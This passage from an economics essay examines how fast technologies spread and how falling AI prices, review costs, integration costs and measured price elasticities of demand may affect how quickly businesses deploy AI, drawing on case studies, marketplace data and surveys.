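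Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) used a much larger sample, covering 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The technologies included railways, electricity, cars, telephones and the internet. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they generally adopted newer technologies sooner after invention. The average lag was more than a century for steam and motor ships and less than ten years for the internet.

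Unlike a deployment gap, an adoption lag runs from the invention to a country's first use of the technology, which may come long before most people there use it. Comin and Hobijn also inferred the lags from how use grew over time in each country, because records of the first use are often missing, so their results depend partly on their economic model.

The trend towards shorter lags may look stronger than it is. A technology from the 1980s can appear in data that end in the early 2000s only if countries adopted it within about 20 years, whereas the data can include countries that adopted steamships up to two centuries after their invention. Early arrival is also weak evidence that widespread use will soon follow. Comin and Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018) finds that poor countries now start using new technologies almost as early as rich ones,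 but that the gap in how much they use them has widened.

Comin and Hobijn's data show that long delays are normal, but the survey does not separate price from other causes. A ship or a computer may cost much the same everywhere, while wages, incomes, electricity supplies and import rules vary. The data therefore do not show how many of the delays a lower price would have ended.

### Worthwhile technology that goes unused

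Research on the energy-efficiency gap deals with price more directly. The gap arises when people buy less energy-saving equipment than seems worthwhile, as they did with compact fluorescent lamps. Adam Jaffe and Robert Stavins argued in *The Energy-Efficiency Gap* (1994) that such a gap can have two very different explanations. Buyers may be making a mistake or facing a market failure, as when a landlord would have to pay for insulation that benefits only the tenant. Or the calculation that the equipment is worth buying may be wrong because it leaves out disruption, risk or lower quality.

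*Information Programs for Technology Adoption* (2004), by Soren Anderson and Richard Newell, examines a US government programme that paid engineers to visit small and medium-sized manufacturers and recommend ways to save energy. The factories carried out only about half of the recommended projects, even though the engineers had estimated the costs and savings. The factories were more likely to adopt projects that paid back quickly, and their choices implied that they wanted a return of 50–100% a year.

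Such demands lower the break-even price considerably. Suppose a project would save a factory $10,000 a year for ten years. At an interest rate of 5%, it is worth up to about $77,000. A manager who wants a return of 50% will pay less than $20,000, and one who wants 100% will pay about $10,000. The price therefore has to fall to between a quarter and an eighth of the level at which a standard calculation predicts adoption. This adds roughly six to nine years to the deployment gap if the price falls by 20% a year, but less than a year if it falls tenfold each year.

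In other cases people turn down technology that costs them nothing. Meredith Fowlie, Michael Greenstone and Catherine Wolfram studied about 30,000 low-income households in Michigan for *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (2018). A government programme offered insulation and other improvements for free. Fewer than 1% of households took part without encouragement, and an intensive campaign of visits and phone calls raised this only to about 6%. Applying took time and paperwork, and some people may not have believed the offer.

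The households that did take part saved less than a third of the energy that the engineers' models had predicted. The improvements cost about twice as much as the energy they saved was worth, so much of the apparent gap was a forecasting error. But that error does not explain why so few people accepted a free offer. Even a modest saving would have left them better off, so the effort of applying evidently mattered more to them than the price.

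These studies cover homes and smaller factories, where saving energy is rarely anyone's main concern. A company may pay more attention to a machine that could replace a large part of its payroll. Still, the studies are good evidence that an engineer's estimate of a price threshold can be several times too high.

### The search for catch-up growth

If a technology can build up unused potential, its history might show a pause followed by a sudden jump. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search for this pattern by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group wanted to know what would happen if governments paused AI development while computer chips kept improving. Developers might catch up very quickly once the pause ended.

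AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs and found no good example of a technology catching up after a pause. A good example needed a clear trend, a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a ban, and then rapid growth back towards the old trend because an important input had improved in the meantime. The graphs came from two collections, one with 135 data sets, mostly on costs and production, and the other with 21 case studies of progress.

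The land speed record came closest. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and did not properly resume until 1963, when drivers began to use jet engines developed for aircraft. The record then rose rapidly for two years but did not quite reach its earlier trend. Optical cables also improved quickly after a pause, but a technical problem had caused the pause, and solving it took three simultaneous changes. After the United States repealed its ban on alcohol in 1933, people drank less than they had before the ban, though the search found no data on production costs.

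This is evidence only against jumps in a technology's performance or production cost. Price-triggered deployment is a rise in use, which can change quite separately from either. The price of LED light fell fairly steadily while LEDs took over much of American lighting, so a graph of the price would show no pause or jump. The search would also have missed the tomato harvester, which had no earlier trend to return to.

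Some of the graphs did show the quantity produced, which is closer to deployment. But a sudden rise in production would have counted only if it followed an interruption from outside, and there has usually been no such interruption when people are waiting for a technology's price to fall. The finding is therefore a reason to doubt that AI capabilities would leap ahead after a pause, but it is little evidence of how quickly people will adopt capabilities that already exist.

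### What separates the fast cases from the slow ones

The table compares three of the fastest cases with three slow ones.

| Case | 10–90 time | Did the old method quickly become scarcer or more expensive? | Could each user switch independently? | Did it work well for most users when sales began? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar irrigation pumps in Pakistan | 2.6–3.9 years | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tomato harvester in California | about 3 years | Yes | Yes | No |
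| Hybrid corn in Iowa | about 4.4 years | No | Yes | Yes |
| Carbon dioxide flooding in US oilfields | 25–35 years | Yes | No | Only in suitable fields |
| Telephone switching at AT&T | 30–40 years | No | No | No |
| Compact fluorescent lamps in the US | 2% of sales after 26 years | No | Yes | No |

The only feature that all three fast cases share is that adopters could act without waiting for anyone else. A tomato grower had to change a great deal, including the seed, the fields and the watering, but could do so alone because the university had already bred the tomato. In contrast, an oil company needed a pipeline, and a telephone exchange had to work with the rest of the network. Being able to act alone was not enough for fast adoption, since anyone could buy a fluorescent lamp but few people did.

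A sudden loss of the old method probably speeds adoption too, because it gives many users a reason to act in the same year and makes delay expensive. But hybrid corn spread quickly without such a shock, and carbon dioxide flooding spread slowly despite one. The distance between users' thresholds should also matter, as it did for AT&T, but nobody has measured it in most of these cases.

Six cases cannot establish any of this. Suppose a feature has no effect on speed, and each case has an even chance of having it. The chance that it appears in all three fast cases and none of the slow ones is 1 in 64. But with ten unrelated features of this kind, the chance that at least one fits perfectly is about 15%, and a historian can easily think of more than ten. Even the best feature in the table has an exception. The answers also involve judgement, and six other technologies might show a different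 pattern.

Even a large company with plenty of capital may not automate a task soon after a machine can do it, as AT&T's experience shows. But the tomato harvester shows that users do not always need decades to reorganise their work around a new machine. A forecaster therefore has to find out which other changes a new technology requires, who can make them, and whether they have already begun.

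## AI prices and studies of when automation pays

AI has become cheaper much faster than solar panels or LED lamps did. The price of reaching a given score on an AI test has recently fallen by 80–90% a year. But reaching a test score is different from completing a piece of work, and a business that uses AI also has to pay for other things.

### Tokens, test scores and completed tasks

Companies that sell AI usually charge by the token, a short chunk of text that a model reads or writes. Because a token from a weak model is worth less than one from a strong model, researchers also estimate the price of a fixed level of performance, such as the lowest price for answering half the questions on a test correctly. A business cares most about the cost of a completed task, which includes failed attempts and the time people spend checking the results.

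Suppose a business uses AI to draft market reports. Each attempt takes 2 million tokens at $5 per million, or $10. An employee who costs $40 an hour spends 15 minutes checking it, which adds another $10. If half the attempts are good enough to use, a usable report costs

($10 for AI + $10 for checking) ÷ 0.5 = $40

If the token price falls by 90%, the cost of the task falls by only 45%, to ($1 + $10) ÷ 0.5 = $22.

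The number of tokens per task can change too. The consultancy Gartner (2026) estimates that AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, need 5–30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot. If a business replaces a chatbot with an agent while the price per token falls to a tenth, its AI bill per task halves at the low end of that range and triples at the high end. The agent may also complete work that the chatbot could not, so the business is not always paying for the same work.

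### How fast prices have fallen

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, measured how quickly the price per token fell for models that matched earlier ones on six benchmark tests. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across the benchmarks and performance levels, the rate of decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

These rates come from trend lines, which can exaggerate how fast prices fell. The lowest price for matching GPT-4 on the science questions fell from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to $0.12 in December 2024, or about 27-fold a year. For GPT-4o's higher score on the same questions, the trend line falls at close to 900-fold a year, but it is based on only four models released within seven months, and the price actually fell about 60-fold in that time. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were also the most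 recent and might not last.

The comparison covers April 2023 to March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. It does not account for reasoning models, which use many more tokens because they write out long workings before answering. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) acknowledges this weakness and adds that the earlier estimates were unusually vulnerable to models that had been tuned to the tests or had already seen the questions.

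Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, dealt with the first problem by pricing a whole test instead of a token. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the token price at the time, taken from archived price lists for April 2024 to November 2025. They then estimated

log(cost of running the test) = *a* + *b* × (test score, rescaled) + *c* × (time)

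where *c* shows how fast the cost changes when the score stays the same. Their main estimate uses only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, since a buyer has little reason to choose the others.

The cost of reaching a given score on science questions and competition mathematics fell five- to tenfold a year. The estimate for software engineering was similar but much less certain, because it rested on 21 data points, compared with 138 for the science questions. The rate depended on how good a model the buyer needed. The price of reaching the highest range of science scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. A business whose task needs only a modest model may therefore gain little from further price cuts.

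Gundlach and colleagues also split the fall between algorithms, hardware and competition. Anyone can run an open-weight model and sell access to it, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They took the price trend for these models, removed the part due to cheaper hardware, and attributed the rest, about threefold a year, to better algorithms. They used the faster fall in the price of closed models to estimate the effect of growing competition. The factors multiply:

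yearly fall in price = algorithms × hardware × competition

If algorithms account for a factor of three in a five- to tenfold fall in prices, hardware and competition together account for a factor of about 1.7 to 3.3. Separating these causes matters for forecasts because competition can lower prices only until sellers have no profit left. The figure for algorithms is what remains after removing the effects of hardware and competition, so it also includes better training data and any other causes.

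Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that list prices fell much more slowly. The price per token halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, but showed no clear trend for flagships. Du sorted the models into these tiers by price, so a flagship that became cheap enough would count as a mid-range model. The analysis also did not account for improvements in quality, and the trend lines fit the data poorly. Du's price history is more useful as evidence of competition. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek launched a reasoning model at $0.55 per million input tokens when OpenAI was charging $15 for its own.

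Gartner forecasts that the cost of running a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) will fall by more than 90% between 2025 and 2030, or at least 37% a year on average. The forecast leaves out the savings from smaller models trained to match larger ones. Gartner also expects AI providers to pass only part of the savings on to business customers.

| Source | What stays the same | Period | Yearly fall |
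|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Test score (price per token) | April 2023–March 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Test score (cost of the whole test) | April 2024–November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Du | Price group (price per token) | 2020–March 2026 | 1.9-fold for economy models, 1.6-fold for mid-range |
| Gartner | Model size (provider's cost) | 2025–2030, forecast | at least 1.6-fold |

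The estimate by Gundlach and colleagues is the most relevant for a task that AI can already do, because it holds performance constant and counts all the tokens. The three price histories end by March 2026, so they cannot show whether prices kept falling at the same rate later that year.

### Why the best models cost more to run

While the price of a given score fell, the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. Suppose the best model costs $100 to run on a test. A year later, another model gets the same score for $10–20, but the new best model gets a higher score and costs $300–1,800. A business therefore pays much less if last year's best score is still enough for its work, but more if it always uses the best model.

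The best models cost more because they are larger and reason for longer. About half of the measured progress on the science questions coincided with higher spending per test. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that these costs will be a lasting burden. He thinks recent training methods help mainly by letting models make good use of longer outputs, which cost money every time a model produces them. A developer can spread the cost of training over millions of users, but not the cost of each answer.

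Epoch AI replied that the cost of a particular capability falls quickly once a model has it. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. The cost of reaching that score fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to fivefold a year. Since the number of tokens fell almost ninefold, the price per token must have roughly tripled, so token prices alone would have given the false impression that the AI had become more expensive.

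Epoch AI roughly estimates that prices fall five- to tenfold a year overall, which matches the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues. At the faster rate, a job that first costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later. But small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be less reliable outside the benchmarks, and models below a certain size may be unable to handle complex work. The cost of real tasks may therefore fall more slowly than the cost of benchmark tasks.

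### Demand and the price of computing power

More efficient AI does not always mean lower spending on computing, because people may use it for more tasks. If demand grows faster than chipmakers and data centres can keep up, the price of computing power rises. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, include this effect in a model published in November:

computing supplied = *κ* × (price of computing)^*η*

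Here *κ* (kappa) is the scale of the infrastructure and *η* (eta) is the elasticity of supply, which measures how strongly suppliers respond to a higher price. In their main case *η* is 1, so doubling the use of computing doubles its price. They also try an *η* of 4, where the same doubling raises the price by 19%, and 0.25, where it raises the price 16-fold. They chose these values to cover a range of possibilities, not from data on computing prices.

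Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for each task to a third, and businesses respond by giving AI nine times as many tasks. Total computing use triples. If *η* is 1 and the infrastructure stays the same, the price of computing also triples, so each task costs as much as before. If the infrastructure grows 2.5-fold, the price of computing rises 20%, and the cost per task falls 60%.

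That growth rate is close to the actual rate for new chips. Epoch AI (2026) reported in November that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If total capacity grows at the same rate and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the world's AI chips can do about 7.5 times as much work of a given difficulty as they could the year before. Demand could still grow faster, especially if many users switch to the most expensive models.

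Scarce computing makes abrupt deployment less likely. In the simple threshold model, a user's decision to adopt does not affect anyone else's costs. But if computing is scarce, a rush of new users raises the price for everyone, and those with the least to gain have to wait.

### When a firm builds its own system

The starting point for research on when automation pays is the 2024 study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, a team led from MIT. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, written by two of the study's authors, explains the method. The researchers identified 414 tasks in a US government database of job tasks that computer vision could take over. They then surveyed people familiar with the work about how accurate a system would have to be.

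They estimated the cost of that accuracy using scaling laws, which describe how a model's accuracy improves with more data and computing. Each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last. They then compared the cost of each system with the wages it would save in firms of different sizes.

Only 23% of the pay for vision tasks went to work that would be worth automating. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work, and a firm with more than a million employees could not profitably automate the last 15%.

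The study's price thresholds also vary widely. Some tasks would not be worth automating even if the system cost only $1,000, while others would justify a system costing $100 million. For costs to fall 100,000-fold, from $100 million to $1,000, takes about 52 years if they fall 20% a year and five years if they fall tenfold a year. The 10–90 time depends only on the middle 80% of thresholds, which must span a narrower range. But the study found that costs have to fall exponentially for the share of tasks worth automating to grow steadily, which points to gradual deployment.

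The cost of a whole system is also unlikely to fall as fast as the price of computing. Brookings warns that the cost of collecting data and adapting the system to each business could become the bottleneck. If computing makes up a fifth of the total cost, making it free would lower the total by only 20%.

### Sharing the cost between firms

A supplier can sell the same system to many firms. Suppose software for checking ingredients costs $200,000 a year to develop and maintain. Each baker in the earlier example spends $2,880 worth of time a year on checking, so the minimum viable scale is about 70 bakers. If 100 bakeries with five bakers each share the software, each bakery pays $2,000 a year and saves $14,400 worth of time.

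But every bakery still needs its own camera and installation. If these cost $15,000 a year, which is more than the bakery saves, the system does not pay, however many bakeries share the software.

Brookings estimates that automation could be cost-effective for up to 88% of vision work, measured by wages, if suppliers served whole industries at competitive prices. Stackpole notes in *Automation may be possible — but when will businesses want to do it?* that companies would also have to share data with one another and reorganise their work so that an outside provider could take over part of it.

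### Automating part of a task

The 2024 study treated automation as all or nothing. Its successor from March 2026, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, lets each firm choose how much of a task to automate:

cost with AI = wages for the work that people still do + cost of the AI system

A more accurate system leaves less work for people, but the last improvements in accuracy are the most expensive. Suppose a firm spends $100,000 a year inspecting parts. One system would take over 80% of the work for $30,000 a year, and a better one would take over all of it for $60,000. The table shows the yearly cost to each firm.

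| | No AI | AI does 80% | AI does 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm pays for the system | $100,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| Ten firms share the cost equally | $100,000 | $23,000 | $6,000 |

A firm acting alone should automate 80% of the work, but firms that share the cost should automate all of it.

To estimate real costs, the researchers trained a vision model in 80 configurations, varying the amount of data, model size and task difficulty. They surveyed 3,778 people about workers' error rates on these tasks. They also used the language model GPT-4o to estimate how many judgements each task involved and how many possible answers each judgement had, and checked its estimates by hand. Inspecting a light truck, for example, takes about 20 yes-or-no judgements, while identifying an animal may mean choosing among 500 species.

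With a small model and limited training, AI could replace 80% of the labour in a task with two possible answers but only 35% in a harder one with 500. A larger model with more data and training raised these figures to 91% and 75%.

If each firm builds its own system, automation is cost-effective for 10.8% of visual work, measured by labour cost. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of that and full automation for 2.4. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, but the few large firms that did would account for much of the work. If one system serves every firm in a narrowly defined industry, the share rises to 96.7%, and if it serves the whole economy, to 99.6%. Even then, the automated work accounts for less than 4% of all US pay, because most work doesn't depend on computer vision.

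The newer study counted only the visual part of each task and estimated the cost of accuracy from its own experiments, so its 10.8% is not directly comparable with the earlier study's 23%.

The researchers conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest option in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their results only partly support this. When one system serves the whole economy, full automation is cheapest for 95.8% of the labour cost, so partial automation seems to result mainly from small scale.

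The jump from 10.8% to 96.7% matters more for abrupt deployment. When costs fall steadily, the largest firms adopt first and smaller ones follow. But a supplier that builds one system for a whole industry can make it affordable to thousands of firms at once. AI that customers rent already works this way, so the firm-level figures probably understate how much work is worth automating now. Those figures also rely on cost estimates from the 2024 study and a survey from late 2023, so they don't reflect much of the recent fall in AI prices.

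The shared figures are based on the assumption that the same system suits every firm in the industry. They leave out each firm's integration costs and any profit for the supplier, so they are best read as an upper limit. The study also holds wages, computing prices and the amount of work constant. It counts only savings on labour, so it leaves out cases where a firm might adopt AI because it does the work better or makes a new product possible.

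The study also assumes that AI can replace a worker once it is as accurate as people usually are. But a business may still want someone to check the output, particularly if the AI makes mistakes its staff don't know how to catch.

### When people have to check the output

Esposito and Zhang add the cost of checking. Consider a task that takes a person one hour at a wage of *w*. The same task with AI takes *k* ÷ *γ* units of computing, where *k* is the amount the task requires, including failed attempts, and *γ* (gamma) is the efficiency of the AI. Each unit costs *p*. Someone also has to spend *v* hours reviewing and correcting the result. Using AI is worthwhile if

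(*p* × *k* ÷ *γ*) + (*w* × *v*) ≤ *w*

Subtracting the review cost, *w* × *v*, from both sides leaves the most that the business can afford to spend on computing:

*p* × *k* ÷ *γ* ≤ (1 − *v*) × *w*

Multiplying by *γ* and dividing by *p* gives the cutoff:

*k* ≤ *γ* × (1 − *v*) × *w* ÷ *p*

AI is worth using for tasks that need no more computing than this cutoff. If the wage is $40 an hour, computing costs $2 a unit, *γ* is 1 and review takes 12 minutes (*v* = 0.2), the cutoff is 16 units. Halving the price of computing or doubling the AI's efficiency raises it to 32. Increasing review time to 36 minutes (*v* = 0.6) instead lowers it from 16 to 8.

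When review takes a full hour, *v* is 1 and the right-hand side is zero. The business would spend $40 on checking to save $40 of work, so any computing cost would be a loss. If review takes longer than doing the work, the business loses money by using AI even if computing is free. The table shows the total cost of a task that a person could do for $40.

| Review time (*v*) | Computing costs $20 | Computing costs $2 | Computing is free |
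|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes (0.2) | $28 | $10 | $8 |
| 30 minutes (0.5) | $40 | $22 | $20 |
| 54 minutes (0.9) | $56 | $38 | $36 |
| 60 minutes (1.0) | $60 | $42 | $40 |
| 72 minutes (1.2) | $68 | $50 | $48 |

Cutting the price of computing from $20 to zero saves $20 in every row, but in the last two rows the total never drops below the $40 that a person costs. Making the AI more reliable helps more when review takes most of the time that AI saves. Cutting review from 54 to 48 minutes doubles the cutoff, which has the same effect as halving the price of computing.

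Differences in review time also spread out the price thresholds. For a task that takes an hour by hand at a wage of $40 an hour, a business can spend up to $36 on computing if review takes 6 minutes, but only $4 if it takes 54. Two tasks with the same wage and computing needs can have thresholds that differ ninefold. If a task takes as long to review as to do, automating it saves no money at any computing price.

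The model assumes that the reviewer earns the same as the person who would otherwise do the work. In many businesses, a senior employee would check what a junior one used to write. If the reviewer earns twice as much, the saving disappears once review takes half an hour, rather than an hour.

The price of computing also depends on how many tasks AI does. In the model, AI starts out doing 20% of tasks. If AI becomes 50% more efficient and the price of computing stays the same, the cutoff rises by half and AI does 30%. But with *η* at 1, the extra demand raises the price of computing by about 15%, so AI does only about 26%. This calculation holds wages and total output fixed, while the full model lets both change.

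Esposito and Zhang assume that *v* is 0.2 for every task instead of estimating it, so their model shows how review affects automation but not how many tasks fail because of it. They also assume that reviewed work is equally good with or without AI. A mistake that the reviewer misses has no cost in the model, although in medicine or engineering it could cost far more than the hour of work saved.

The model assumes that the infrastructure is already in place, so it leaves out integration costs as well. Suppose it costs $60,000 to fit AI into a company's systems. In the first row of the table, each task saves $12 when computing costs $20, so the company needs 5,000 tasks to recover the integration cost. When computing costs $2, each task saves $30 and 2,000 tasks are enough. Free computing would lower this only to 1,875. After a large price cut, the number of tasks needed to break even depends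 almost entirely on the costs of integration and review.

Cheaper computing might also reduce the time people spend on review. A business could have several models attempt the same task and ask people to check only the results where the models disagree. If this cut review from 60 minutes to 30, a task that was not worth automating at any computing price would become worthwhile once computing cost less than $20. This would work only if software could find the mistakes that people now have to look for.

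## What AI use so far shows about price

If price is what limits AI use, businesses should use more AI as it gets cheaper. Sales records from AI companies and marketplaces offer a partial test. Buyers respond to price, but they usually respond more to what a model can do. The records contain little information about businesses that have never bought AI.

### How strong a response the threshold model predicts

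The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in use when the price rises by 1%. In the threshold model, it depends on the spread of users' break-even prices (*s*) and on how many users have already adopted.

| Spread of break-even prices (*s*) | Elasticity when 10% have adopted | Elasticity when 50% have adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −7.0 | −3.2 |
| 0.5 | −3.5 | −1.6 |
| 1.5 | −1.2 | −0.5 |
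| 2.5 | −0.7 | −0.3 |

If most users had similar thresholds, a 1% price cut would add several percent to the number of users around the time AI became worth buying. A weaker response suggests that thresholds are far apart or that something other than price is limiting use. Deployment could still be abrupt, because AI prices fall so fast. If thresholds have a spread of 1.5 and the cost falls fivefold each year, use rises from 10% to 90% in 2.4 years.

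### What Anthropic's business customers buy

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) studied a million exchanges from August 2025 between Claude and the software of Anthropic's business customers. An automated system matched each exchange to a task in a US government database of job tasks. The report then compared each task's average cost with its share of all use.

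AI use was higher for more expensive tasks. Computing and mathematical tasks cost over 50% more than sales tasks, yet made up 44% of the exchanges. Across broad occupational groups, a 1% higher cost was associated with about 3% more use.

The relationship reversed when the researchers compared tasks within the same occupational group and adjusted for how people worked with Claude. A 1% higher cost was then associated with 0.29% less use, so a 10% price cut would raise use by only about 3%. Appel and colleagues call this estimate preliminary and conclude that what the model can do, and how much a business gains from automating the task, matter more than the cost of running the model.

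The main weakness of this conclusion is that the data leave out tasks too expensive to attempt. Suppose Claude can write a product description for 10 cents, fix a software bug for $2 and review a set of contracts for $500, and a business values these at 20 cents, $50 and $300. The business buys the first two, and may buy the bug fix more often because it gains more from it. The records don't include the contract review, the only task that price rules out. The business would start buying it if the cost fell to $250, but nobody could have predicted that from the first two tasks.

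A task's share of use also depends on how often the work comes up. The report gives the example that people debug software far more often than they negotiate circus contracts. The data also come from a single month, so they show how use differs between tasks but not how use of one task changes when its price falls. The study is good evidence that running costs do not determine which of the affordable tasks businesses choose, but it cannot show how many more tasks businesses would use AI for if the price were lower.

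It also identifies a cost that token prices leave out. Tasks with longer answers needed much more background material. A 1% longer input was associated with only a 0.38% longer output. At that rate, an answer twice as long goes with about six times as much input. A programmer can usually give Claude a whole program, but a sales strategy may depend on facts that only a few account managers know. Collecting such information is an integration cost, and cheaper tokens do little to reduce it.

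### Estimates from a model marketplace

OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to hundreds of AI models, is a better place to see whether customers respond to price, because they can switch models by changing one line of text. But published estimates of their price sensitivity vary widely because they compare different things.

The simplest way to estimate how price affects use is to plot each model's use against its price. *State of AI* (2026) did this and found that models priced 10% lower had only 0.5–0.7% more use. But expensive models tend to be better, which hides some of the effect of price.

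*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices. When a host's price was 1% higher, its use was about 1.1% lower. Some of that response may come from OpenRouter's software, which chooses a host for the customer partly by price.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, compared AI models using weekly data from February 2024 to May 2026. After adjusting for capability, speed and other features, they estimated a price elasticity of demand of about −0.7. They doubt this figure, because a seller facing such weak price sensitivity could earn more by raising its price. Their other methods, based on price changes and profit margins, gave values of up to about −2.

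The table shows what each estimate would imply for a tenfold price cut if the elasticity stayed the same throughout.

| Source | What the researchers compared | Elasticity | Use after a tenfold price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State of AI* | Models, ignoring quality | about −0.06 | 1.1 times as high |
| Appel and colleagues | Similar tasks done by Claude | −0.29 | 1.9 times |
| Zhang and colleagues | Models, adjusting for capability | −0.7 to −2 | 5 to 100 times |
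| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same model | −1.1 | 13 times |

The last two rows overstate how much total AI use would grow. If one host cuts its price by 10% and gains 11% more business, all of the extra business may have come from other hosts. Demirer and colleagues therefore think that the short-run elasticity of the whole market is well below 1, but that the long-run response could be larger, since firms take time to decide whether to use AI at all.

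Capability affects use much more than price does. In the main estimate by Zhang and colleagues, a model one standard deviation more capable than another gets about 15 times as much use at the same price. The weaker model would have to be roughly 50 times cheaper to get as much use. With a price elasticity of −2, it would need to be only about four times cheaper.

OpenRouter's own growth also suggests that price was not the main cause. Its weekly traffic rose almost 14,000-fold, from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. Over the same period, the price of a given level of quality fell by about 71% a year, or 27-fold in total. Price alone could explain the growth only if the elasticity were about −2.9, which is outside the range of the estimates. Much of the growth probably came from better models, agents that use many more tokens per task, and new customers.

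Existing customers move quickly when a better model appears. Zhang and colleagues estimate that half of the eventual shift to a new model happens within five and a half weeks. These customers had already adopted AI, and most are software developers who chose a marketplace that makes switching easy. A company deciding whether to automate its accounts department for the first time will take longer.

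### Why many buyers pass up cheaper models

Open-weight models provide a nearly direct test of whether people will switch to save money. Demirer and colleagues found them almost 90% cheaper than closed models with similar test scores. Open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's traffic rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, but fell back to 25% by December, after a popular closed model for programming came out. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled 80% of tokens on average, at six times the price of open models.

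Nagle and Yue estimated that switching to the best-value open models could save AI customers about $25 billion a year. But MIT Sloan reports that this figure leaves out the cost of switching. A business has to test the new model on its own work and may have to rewrite its prompts. It may also worry about privacy or reliability, which test scores don't measure. So some of the estimated saving is probably not real, as with the energy-saving projects that factories turned down.

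Customers choose cheaper models where quality matters less. In late 2025 they paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation but 17 cents for translation. Most traffic went to models well below the best available. A threshold model would predict this if each use had its own required level of quality.

Low prices may also be temporary. Zhang and colleagues found that two heavily used models, one from Google and one from DeepSeek, became more expensive after their introductory prices had attracted customers. More often, a model keeps the same price until a better model replaces it, so researchers have had few large price cuts on existing models to study.

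### Uber's AI bill

By April 2026, Uber had spent its entire budget for the year for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, according to *Uber's tech chief says the AI 'tokenmaxxing' era is ending* (Stanciuc, 2026). The tool had spread to 5,000 engineers at $500–2,000 each a month, or $2.5–10 million a month in total, according to *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up* (Watkins, 2026). The bill grew because people used the tool so much, not because its price went up.

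Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month on each AI programming tool, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese columnist 江瀚视野 (2026) in *四个月烧光全年AI预算，为啥连Uber也烧不起token了？*. It also sent simpler tasks to cheaper models, limited session length, showed engineers what each session cost and experimented with open-weight models.

*Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026) reports Uber's own figures, which show that by August weekly requests to AI agents were 9.4 times their February level. Total AI spending had been stable since April, so spending alone would not reveal the growth in use. With the same model, the cost per thousand requests had fallen by 34% from its April peak. Uber was therefore sensitive to price, but it responded mainly by making each request cheaper rather than by making fewer requests.

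Even a large AI bill can be small compared with an engineer's pay. *Мільйони доларів за токени* (InternetUA, 2026) cites data from the software company Jellyfish suggesting that the heaviest AI users among programmers are twice as productive but use ten times the resources. Suppose an ordinary user spends $200 a month on tokens, a heavy user spends $2,000, and another engineer would cost $15,000. The heavy user's extra output then costs $1,800 a month, much less than hiring another engineer.

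The calculation depends on whether the extra output is worth having. If most of the additional code is of little use, or takes a long time to check, $1,800 is too much. Uber had doubts about the value of the work as well as its cost. Its president said the company could not yet link higher AI spending to more successful features.

Other companies have become more careful too. The software company Atlassian has given its engineers AI budgets. *Tokenomics*, by the trading firm Citadel Securities, interprets a fall in an index of AI spending in mid-2026 as a possible shift to cheaper models. But the index also falls when model prices fall, so the drop is weak evidence that customers changed their behaviour.

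### Business surveys and reasons for not using AI

Marketplace data leave out businesses that have never bought AI, but surveys of all businesses include them. According to the Census Bureau figures that Appel and colleagues cite, the share of US firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in early August 2025. If the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year over that period, a price elasticity of only −0.2 to −0.3 would explain the whole increase. AI also became much more capable, so the effect of price was probably even smaller.

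That calculation assumes that firms paid the falling token price. Many pay a fixed monthly subscription for each employee, which does not necessarily get cheaper when tokens do. The later Census figure of 24.6% for early October 2026 comes from the broader question about any business function, so it cannot be used to extend the comparison.

Adoption also varies by industry. In August 2025, about a quarter of firms in the information sector used AI, roughly ten times the share in hotels and restaurants. Firms in both industries could buy the same models at the same prices, so the difference must come from how much useful work AI could do for them or how easily they could fit it into their operations.

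When the Census Bureau asked firms in the winter of 2023–24 why they did not use AI, the most common answer was that it did not apply to their business. This counts against the idea that many firms were waiting for a lower price. However, price may still have been a barrier for some firms that gave this answer. The owner of a five-person bakery could reasonably say that computer vision does not apply to the business, even if a system costing $1,000 a year would be well worth having. Some of the firms have also probably changed their minds since then as AI improved.

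### Light use and whole processes

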